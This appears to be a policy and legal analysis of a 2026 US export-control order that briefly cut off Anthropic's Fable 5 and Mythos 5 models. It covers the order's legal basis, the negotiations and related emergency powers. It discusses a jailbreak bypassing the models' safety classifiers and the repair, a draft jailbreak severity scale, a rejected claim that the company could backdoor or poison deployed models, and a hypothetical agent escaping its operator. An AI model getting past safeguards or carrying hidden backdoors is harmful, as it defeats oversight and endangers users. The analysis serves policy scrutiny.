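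Some critics suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security.

### Who supplied the technical judgement

Amazon ran the test that started the process. It had invested billions in Anthropic and had no obvious commercial reason to damage the company, which makes its report more credible. Amazon's researchers had found a bypass, but that does not mean they considered it grounds for withdrawing the model. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including other developers' models.

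Officials then consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", a White House official told *Politico*. NSA staff had the skills to reproduce the bypass and compare Fable with other models, but it is unclear whether they did so or only read the report. The agency had been asking for export controls before the report existed, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a body with no position on the matter.

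Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took questions about the order in July at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (S&P Global, 2026). BIS runs export controls, and Kessler had joined some of the calls with Amodei. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Jassy's warning had led to the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

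Kessler also said that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that none had to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their approval. This lets BIS act quickly, but it also removes a point at which an expert from another department could have objected.

Kessler's answers, as S&P Global reported them, do not make clear when the testing took place. CAISI may have tested the bypass overnight, between Amazon's call and the letter. BIS may have relied on general tests from before the release, when, according to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Or the department may have acted on Amazon's report and the NSA's view of it, with CAISI testing the bypass only afterwards.

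Anthropic's post of 30 June confirms that CAISI had by then tested both the old and the new safeguards, but it gives no dates. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards before the letter, or afterwards as a baseline for judging the repair. The post also says that CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of a government opinion, and CAISI had been told to pause its public reports. If the summary is accurate and CAISI already held that opinion on 12 June, the department either did not ask its own testers or decided that strong safeguards were not enough. If CAISI formed the opinion later, the department restricted the model before its testers had finished.

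In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations behind the order, name everyone who had helped prepare them, and say whether the department had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). On 3 August, five senators were still asking in a letter which agencies and officials evaluate the risk of a model (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

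### Eighteen days of negotiation

The review of the order was mostly a negotiation. Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts said officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had written when it released Fable 5 that such guardrails were probably impossible for any model, and many security experts agree, so a government that insisted on them could never have lifted the order.

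The government first eased the order on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex to the letter named more than 100 American companies and government agencies, and their foreign employees could use the model too. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

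The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the version with more. This makes sense if the aim is to control who uses a dangerous capability, since officials knew every organisation on the list but could not know who Fable's customers were. The bypass that set off the order was irrelevant to this first step in lifting it, because someone who already has Mythos gains little from bypassing Fable's safeguards.

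For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic had already built in what it calls a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. It says that all the jailbreaks reported by 30 June fell within that margin or among the ambiguous requests just beyond it.

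False alarms can also weaken security. According to the five senators, the victim of the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because an American model's refusals hindered the work. The senators did not name the American model, so the episode cannot be attributed to Fable's new classifier, but it shows how stricter filters can push defenders towards models that American officials trust less.

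On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Lutnick, in his letter, based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

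Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from its staff.
- It will notify the government of serious jailbreaks and share the repairs so that officials can test them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
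- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Most of these promises concern later models. They would give CAISI and the security agencies better access than they had in June, but none sets a standard that a repair must meet before an order ends. The government also kept some influence after the order ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with it on which other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could have Mythos 5. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the formally voluntary route set out in the June executive order.

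### A scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments have no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so in June one side could call the same finding minor and the other a cyber weapon. To avoid repeating that argument, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Testers score a jailbreak on four criteria. The right-hand column shows how these criteria apply to Amazon's finding, as far as the public facts allow.

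| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow, including weaker AI models | None, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets and types of attack | Several vulnerabilities, one demonstration of an attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little effort or skill to use it | Probably high, since the requests were simple |
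| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Disputed, given the unproven suspicion that Nolan relays |

Testers add up the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the level, for instance if the flaw will take a long time to repair, but may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, testers stop and rate it level 0, whatever its other features. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have been rated level 0 for this reason.

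The draft illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools can understate the danger when several companies sell capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each company can cite the others' models, so a jailbreak of any one scores zero even though attackers have gained a great deal from the group. The rule also favours developers whose rivals have just caught up. A government might reasonably want to act against all such models together, which a scale for single jailbreaks does not address.

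CAISI would be a natural choice to do the scoring, since the capability score depends on tests of other companies' models and CAISI can already test models from several developers. A developer also has an interest in a low result. Officials would still have to decide which level justifies an order and how much time a company gets to respond at each level. If they had made those decisions in advance, the calls on 12 June could have been about a score and the evidence for it.

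### Speed, precision and evidence

The case shows that a government can take a hosted model offline in an evening, but it is less clear that the government needed to decide so fast. By Friday night Anthropic had checked that GPT-5.5 could match what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. Government testers with the same report could have made that comparison during the day, and a few hours of testing might have told officials whether the bypass was narrow or universal. *Transformer* argues that no formal testing process or agreed threshold lay behind the decision. That criticism is too harsh if CAISI tested the bypass before the letter, but the government has published nothing showing that it did.

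The order was also poorly targeted. It was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too. According to the MP Al Carns, British hospitals, companies and researchers lost a tool they were using. *Transformer* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting everyone out, and chose export controls for that reason. If so, the stated concern about foreign nationals was partly a legal route to a general shutdown. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the model itself could also keep some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the repair. Those researchers waited two weeks for the letter that restored their access.

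An export licence requirement governs who may receive a technology. But on 12 June officials wanted a model to respond differently to certain requests, and they had to seek that change by telephone, threatening to impose the licence requirement. In August the five senators asked what legal authority supports such informal demands, how the government records them, and what chance a company has to present its own technical evidence. Anthropic made its case to the same officials who were about to issue the order, and had no independent expert to appeal to that evening.

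The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. Outside researchers who find jailbreaks could become less open too. Amazon engineers joked afterwards that their company had "snitched". A firm that depends on another developer's model now has to consider that if it reports a flaw to Washington, its own staff and customers could lose access to the model.

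## How far export control law reaches a running model

Export controls govern which goods and knowledge may leave a country and which foreigners may have them. The US Commerce Department can impose one on a company within hours, as it did on Anthropic in June 2026. But Congress wrote the law for things that one party sends to another, such as chips or a technical drawing. People who use a hosted model never receive a copy of it, and the one lawsuit over the June order ended before any court decided whether the law covers such use.

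### Items, licences and letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and technology. The regulations define "technology" narrowly, as the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another item, such as the instructions for making a machine part. BIS sorts sensitive items into numbered categories, and exporters apply to it for any licence they need.

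A deemed export counts as an export to the country where the recipient most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Texas who gives controlled designs to a colleague from India has therefore exported them to India, unless the colleague is a US citizen or permanent resident. The rule is awkward for companies with international staff, and Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that officials had generally exempted emerging technologies from the rule because they worried about the effect on American business.

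Changing the published rules takes time because BIS normally has to announce a proposal and invite comments. An is-informed letter lets BIS skip that step. According to Kessler, it also lets BIS skip the interdepartmental review that licence applications go through.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, ECRA allows these letters for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. A public rule covering the same trade often follows.

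A chip exporter knows what the item is, who is buying it and when it ships. The letter to Anthropic named two models and covered "any destination worldwide", but it named no buyers, according to the text quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until that evening, Anthropic had not needed an export licence to offer either model to anyone.

### The two legal grounds

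Lutnick cited one provision on emerging technology and another on foreign military intelligence. Both are weak grounds for a worldwide ban, for different reasons.

Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Officials do not have to show that a particular buyer is dangerous, so this provision suits a worldwide order better than the other provision does. But Dawn reported that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used it before, so there is no earlier case to show how much evidence or procedure it requires.

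The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked about that procedure in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They read section 4817 as requiring an interagency process with public notice before officials can identify a technology as subject to control. They asked whether the department had completed that process and, if not, why it could go ahead. The department could reply that an interim control is useful only if it can come before a long process. That is a reasonable argument for delaying the process by a few weeks, but the letter set no date by which it would begin.

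The provision also applies only to "technology", and Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the government had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered weights, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before companies sold access to chatbots.

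Section 744.22(b) of the regulations expressly allows BIS to send an is-informed letter, but BIS must find an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in one of a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Lawyers at Mayer Brown think the public record on the models' hacking abilities gives that finding some factual basis, but they found no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

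The government's best answer is that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Canada. This is a real problem with hosted services, but many other products have it too. If the risk of evasion were enough to justify a wider ban, the list of countries in section 744.22 would hardly matter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

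Combining the two provisions solves part of the problem, because section 4817 is not limited to certain countries and section 744.22 authorises the letter. But the order requires a licence only for exports and similar transfers. If a foreigner's use of a hosted model is not an export, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers without a licence.

### Whether remote use is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, the dangerous content it produces, and any access to the model.

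| Object of control | What would count as the export | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copying them to a server abroad, or giving them to a foreign employee | The developer's foreign staff and data centres abroad |
| Outputs | Sending a foreign user information needed for a controlled item | Foreign users whose requests produce such information |
| Access | Letting a foreign user send any prompt | Every foreign user |

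Model weights fit export control law best, because they are a file that one person can give to another. But controlling them would do little in an emergency like the one in June 2026, because ordinary customers of a hosted model never receive the weights.

Remote access to a model is the hardest activity to fit under export control law. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The *Harvard Law Review* essay cites a 2016 rule as further support. In that rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily "release" the technology behind it, and that merely being able to reach the technology is not a release. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question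 does not see its weights or design.

The government might reply that a user can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that a skilled person can also work backwards from ordinary software to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who ask far too few questions to copy anything, but less so for a laboratory sending millions of queries. A developer could deal with that by limiting heavy use without banning foreigners.

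Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further and wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. On this view, Anthropic could have read the letter as covering only transfers of the models themselves. But Lutnick was threatening criminal penalties, and few companies would have risked acting on that reading.

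The government's strongest argument is that a model's outputs can be exports. The regulations control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, along with "technology", which includes the information needed to develop or use them. If a model writes such information for a user in another country, that is arguably an export, just as it would be if an engineer had emailed it. The government could make this argument without showing that the user had received the model itself.

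But it justifies much less than a ban on all foreign use, because most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that the company's safeguards cannot reliably stop the controlled answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that answers the model has not yet written are again only potential access, and that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs.

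If a court accepted the outputs argument, the case would depend largely on technical evidence. Judges would need to know how often dangerous answers get through, whether they contain anything an attacker could not find elsewhere, and whether a narrower filter would stop them. CAISI could help answer those questions, but BIS can send a letter without publishing any technical finding.

### The Remote Access Security Act

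The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over remote use. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. At the time, BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. It was still going through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

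The U.S. House of Representatives' version of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access broadly, as a foreign person's access to a controlled item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". That could include access to a hosted model, but only if the model is a controlled item. The bill would settle the question of access but not whether a model counts as technology.

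IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure services is too narrow even for the bill's main purpose of controlling rented chips. A definition written for rented computing might also not cover a chatbot that a company sells as a finished service.

Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. In December 2025, the bill's Senate sponsors similarly stated that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Their statement is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the law before June, but it would count for less in court because Congress sometimes passes a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

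### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, on 23 June, in the federal court in Washington. Legion, based in San Jose, California, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

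Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it while the case went on. Its complaint alleged that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and breached two other laws, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. These were the Administrative Procedure Act, under which people normally challenge federal agency decisions, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law that protects the exchange of "informational materials". The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented it.

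Legion would have faced a difficult precedent. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a case brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. The Commerce Department had accused the company of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, whose members generally may not receive American exports. Changji argued that ECRA allowed listings over threats such as weapons and terrorism but not over human rights. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, explained that ECRA shields nearly all export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still claim that officials exceeded their powers (acted *ultra vires*), but it has to show that they broke a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute. Katsas quoted an earlier judge who had called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning that it is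 unlikely to succeed. The court refused to suspend the listing.

That test weakens several of the arguments against the June order. BIS itself issued the advisory opinions and defined a deemed export, and Katsas doubted that an agency exceeds its powers merely by breaking its own rules. ECRA's silence on remote access does not help a challenger either, because silence is not a prohibition. The act also lets the Commerce Secretary take any other lawful action necessary to carry it out, and the court relied on that clause to uphold the listing. Changji pointed to a pending bill that would have added human rights to the grounds for listing. Katsas answered that the bill could simply settle the dispute, and the government could give the same answer about the Remote Access Security Act.

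A challenger could still argue that a general power to carry out an export law does not extend to services that are not exports. If section 4817 requires public notice first, the statute itself also limits that power. Changji's appeal did not test its separate constitutional claim that the department had denied it due process. But judges defer to the government on national security, so an order could survive even if it rested on a doubtful reading of the law.

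Timing is another obstacle to getting a ruling. Legion sued 11 days into an 18-day order. To get a ruling, a developer would have had to keep fighting the officials it was negotiating with, and once they lifted the order, a court had little left to stop.

### Dangers that export controls miss

Even if remote use counts as an export, the law covers only part of what an emergency may involve, because an American hacker in Ohio does not need an export licence to use an American model. The June order stopped such people only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Companies may gain that ability as they prepare for another order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to work out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which of their internal tools send requests to a restricted model. Once developers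 and their customers can sort users by nationality, a similar order would leave the model available to everyone in the United States who is not a foreigner, including criminals.

Open-weight models present a different gap. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software that has already spread widely to the public, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion, but it fits downloadable weights much better than Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic never published. BIS could try to stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights. McGuire said that, judging by the government's approach in June, he could not see how it could permit an open-source version of Mythos. Once the weights were published, the exclusion would probably apply. An American developer's licence also has no effect on a model that a Chinese company releases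 from China.

Some emergencies have no foreign element. When a chatbot encourages an American teenager to self-harm, the harm comes from the conversation, not from a transfer of technology abroad. ECRA's listed purposes include preventing the spread of weapons, countering terrorism and carrying out foreign policy, but not product safety. If an AI agent escapes its operator's control on servers in the United States, there may be no foreign recipient to license. BIS might find a foreign user and send a letter on that basis, but its stated reason would have little to do with the danger.

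### Private letters and the need for speed

Officials can easily use a power unfairly when they exercise it by private letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that major policies increasingly come in letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Other developers could not read the letter to learn what to avoid until journalists obtained copies. The department also gave no public reason for restricting Anthropic but not its competitors.

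Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell what the department is testing for. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two possible standards. Officials could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something new, which was in effect Anthropic's position. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second standard is stricter, and the case for it is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But it would cover nearly every advanced model, since nearly all of them can do something dangerous.

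Hoefer also warns that the stricter standard is much easier to administer. One demonstration is enough to show that a model has an ability, but to decide whether that ability is new, officials have to know what every comparable model can do. An agency without technical staff will therefore tend towards the broader restriction, whatever policy it prefers. No published rule links CAISI's findings to a particular restriction.

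The government's defenders can answer that it had no other fast tool. McGuire recalled that the Biden administration spent a year discussing the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered only the international side of the problem. Just Security's article criticises the secrecy but accepts that one-off private directives may be the Commerce Department's only option until the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. At the July hearing, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

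The need for speed is a good reason to skip public consultation on the first evening, but it does not explain why the letter stayed private afterwards or had no end date. The department could have published a summary within days and let the order lapse unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence. As a longer-term alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary holding category. Every developer would then know the threshold, but to set it BIS would have to do the technical work that a private letter lets it avoid.

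The June order ended as informally as it began. Lutnick eased it in a letter of 26 June that referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When he withdrew the remaining controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say how low the risk had to be, although the four members of Congress had asked for such criteria on 18 June.

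### Controlling too much or too little

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls as an under secretary of commerce, sees the Anthropic case as a new form of an old dilemma. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, he writes that too little control lets adversaries obtain technology that strengthens their militaries, while too much costs American companies the sales that fund their next products and drives customers to foreign suppliers, who then improve. He cites night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption as past examples.

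Reinsch thinks both camps in Washington are wrong, because those who want strict controls assume that American technology will always be better, and those who want to sell it everywhere ignore how much will end up in China and Russia. He also doubts that companies can fix the problem permanently with better safeguards. He would prefer that the United States innovate faster than its rivals, which is sensible long-term policy but does not help an official who has to decide what to do about a jailbreak the same day.

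His account of over-control is more useful for that decision. An order of a few weeks is unlikely to create a foreign competitor by itself, but customers who lose a service overnight have a reason to keep a second supplier, perhaps a Chinese one. An order also does more damage when it cuts off more harmless users. McGuire pointed out that Canadians could not use the models in June while, in his view, loopholes still let the chips used to build such models reach China. Britain's AISI also lost access, according to The Next Web. It had been evaluating the two models, so the order interrupted work that could have helped officials judge whether they needed the restriction.

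## Emergency economic, procurement and production powers

Besides export controls, American officials have four economic powers they might use against a deployed model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president ban dealings that involve foreigners. The Commerce Department can ban technology linked to foreign adversaries. Government agencies can exclude a supplier from their own systems as a "supply chain risk". The Defense Production Act lets the president tell companies whose orders to fill first. These powers were developed to impose sanctions, counter spying and manage shortages, and none is well suited to dealing with a dangerous American model.

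| | IEEPA | Foreign-adversary technology rules | Supply chain designation | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | President | Commerce Secretary | Head of the agency that buys the product | President, usually through a department |
| On what finding | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Unacceptable risk from technology tied to an adversary | Risk of sabotage or manipulation | Defence needs, plus a shortage if the order controls civilian supply |
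| How fast | Hours | Nearly three years in the Kaspersky case | Days | Days |
| Against whom | Anyone dealing in property with a foreign interest | Foreign suppliers and firms that trade in their products | Government suppliers and contractors | Businesses in the United States |
| On whose technical judgement | The act names nobody | Commerce, with intelligence and homeland security agencies | Officials of the same agency | Officials who plan defence supplies |
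| How it ends | The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it | Commerce withdraws the ban | The agency reconsiders or a court intervenes | The company fills the order or officials withdraw it |

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The president can then block or prohibit many kinds of transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president can act very quickly under IEEPA. In 2025 President Trump used it to raise a tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, then to 125% the next day, according to the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*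 (2026).

A dangerous model made in California does not fit these conditions easily. The threat is foreign if Russian intelligence is using the model, but mostly domestic if American criminals are. The model also belongs to an American company, so the government would have to point to some foreign interest in it, such as a foreign customer's subscription or a foreign fund's shares in the developer. The Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions programmes, defines such interests very broadly. An order to stop serving foreigners could probably meet that condition, but an order to stop serving Americans would be much harder to defend.

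The act also exempts "information or informational materials" in any format, including films, compact discs and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, reasoning that the videos people share on the app are informational materials. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so a developer could make the same argument.

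The government would have two replies. First, the exemption doesn't cover some exports that the government controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons, and these might include attack code. Second, Treasury rules generally limit the exemption to material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction, whereas a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. The second reply is strong for a hosted model but weak for open weights, which are a finished file. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June order raised the exemption but ended before a ruling.

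On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The majority said that regulating does not include taxing, and that Congress has always granted tariff powers expressly and with limits.

The ruling limits broad readings of the act but does little to protect a company from an outright ban, because the statute still lets a president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. The majority described the act's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An order to cut off foreign users of a named model resembles that description, but a permanent licensing system for AI models inside the United States does not. A president who based such a system on the word "regulate" would be making much the same argument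 that failed for tariffs.

Chief Justice Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He wrote that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress for highly consequential powers, even under an emergency statute. He also objected that no president had imposed tariffs under the act in half a century. A developer could make the same objection to the first IEEPA order against an American model. But this stricter test did not have a majority, because Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case.

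### Technology linked to foreign adversaries

In May 2019 Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which gave the Commerce Department a more specialised power. The department can ban transactions in information technology that comes from people under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, if it finds that the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

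In June 2024, the department used this power to ban a product for the first time, antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. American officials had distrusted the company for years, and in 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had told civilian federal agencies to remove its software. The Justice Department referred the case to Commerce in 2021. Commerce sent Kaspersky a preliminary finding in October 2023, considered its response, and issued the final ban eight months after the preliminary finding. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers in July 2024 and stop updating existing customers' software at the end of September.

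The Commerce office that administers these rules made the technical finding in consultation with other agencies. The 2019 order has the Director of National Intelligence assess foreign threats and the Department of Homeland Security assess vulnerable products. In Kaspersky's case, Commerce reasoned that antivirus software can see and change almost everything on a computer, and that the Russian government could force the company to exploit that access. Kaspersky objected that the department had relied on theoretical concerns instead of thoroughly examining its products. The objection was accurate but did not answer the department's argument, because Russia could force the company to exploit its access even if the software were flawless.

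This kind of finding depends on who controls a supplier, which intelligence analysts can judge without testing anything. In an emergency over a jailbreak, officials would need to know within hours how the model behaves, but the procedure normally gives a company 30 days to respond to a preliminary finding.

American developers are largely outside the power because they do not answer to a foreign adversary. A jailbreak of Fable 5, however serious, would not have made Anthropic subject to it. The power applies more readily to Chinese models. Commerce could try to stop a Chinese developer from selling hosted access in the United States, or an American cloud company from offering a Chinese open-weight model, but Americans who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

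### The supply chain case against Anthropic

Procurement law lets an agency keep risky products out of its own systems. In March 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, used this power to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), it was the first such designation of an American company.

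The dispute began over a contract. Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department demanded terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think the model was reliable enough to control weapons and feared that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept. It refused, and that day Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

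Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on two statutes, which sent the company to two different courts:

- Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military networks, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged this designation in a federal district court in California.
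- Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and includes the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. An excluded company has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

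The department's case against Anthropic depended on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, possibly through a hidden "backdoor". He also argued that the contract restrictions gave Anthropic a veto over operations, and that the company had become hostile in the press.

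The backdoor claim was wrong. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The company cannot see the department's prompts either. An installed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each replacement first. In court, the government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

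The process made such a mistake more likely. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two results

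Judge Rita Lin of the California court provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract, and that Hegseth had never properly considered milder measures. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

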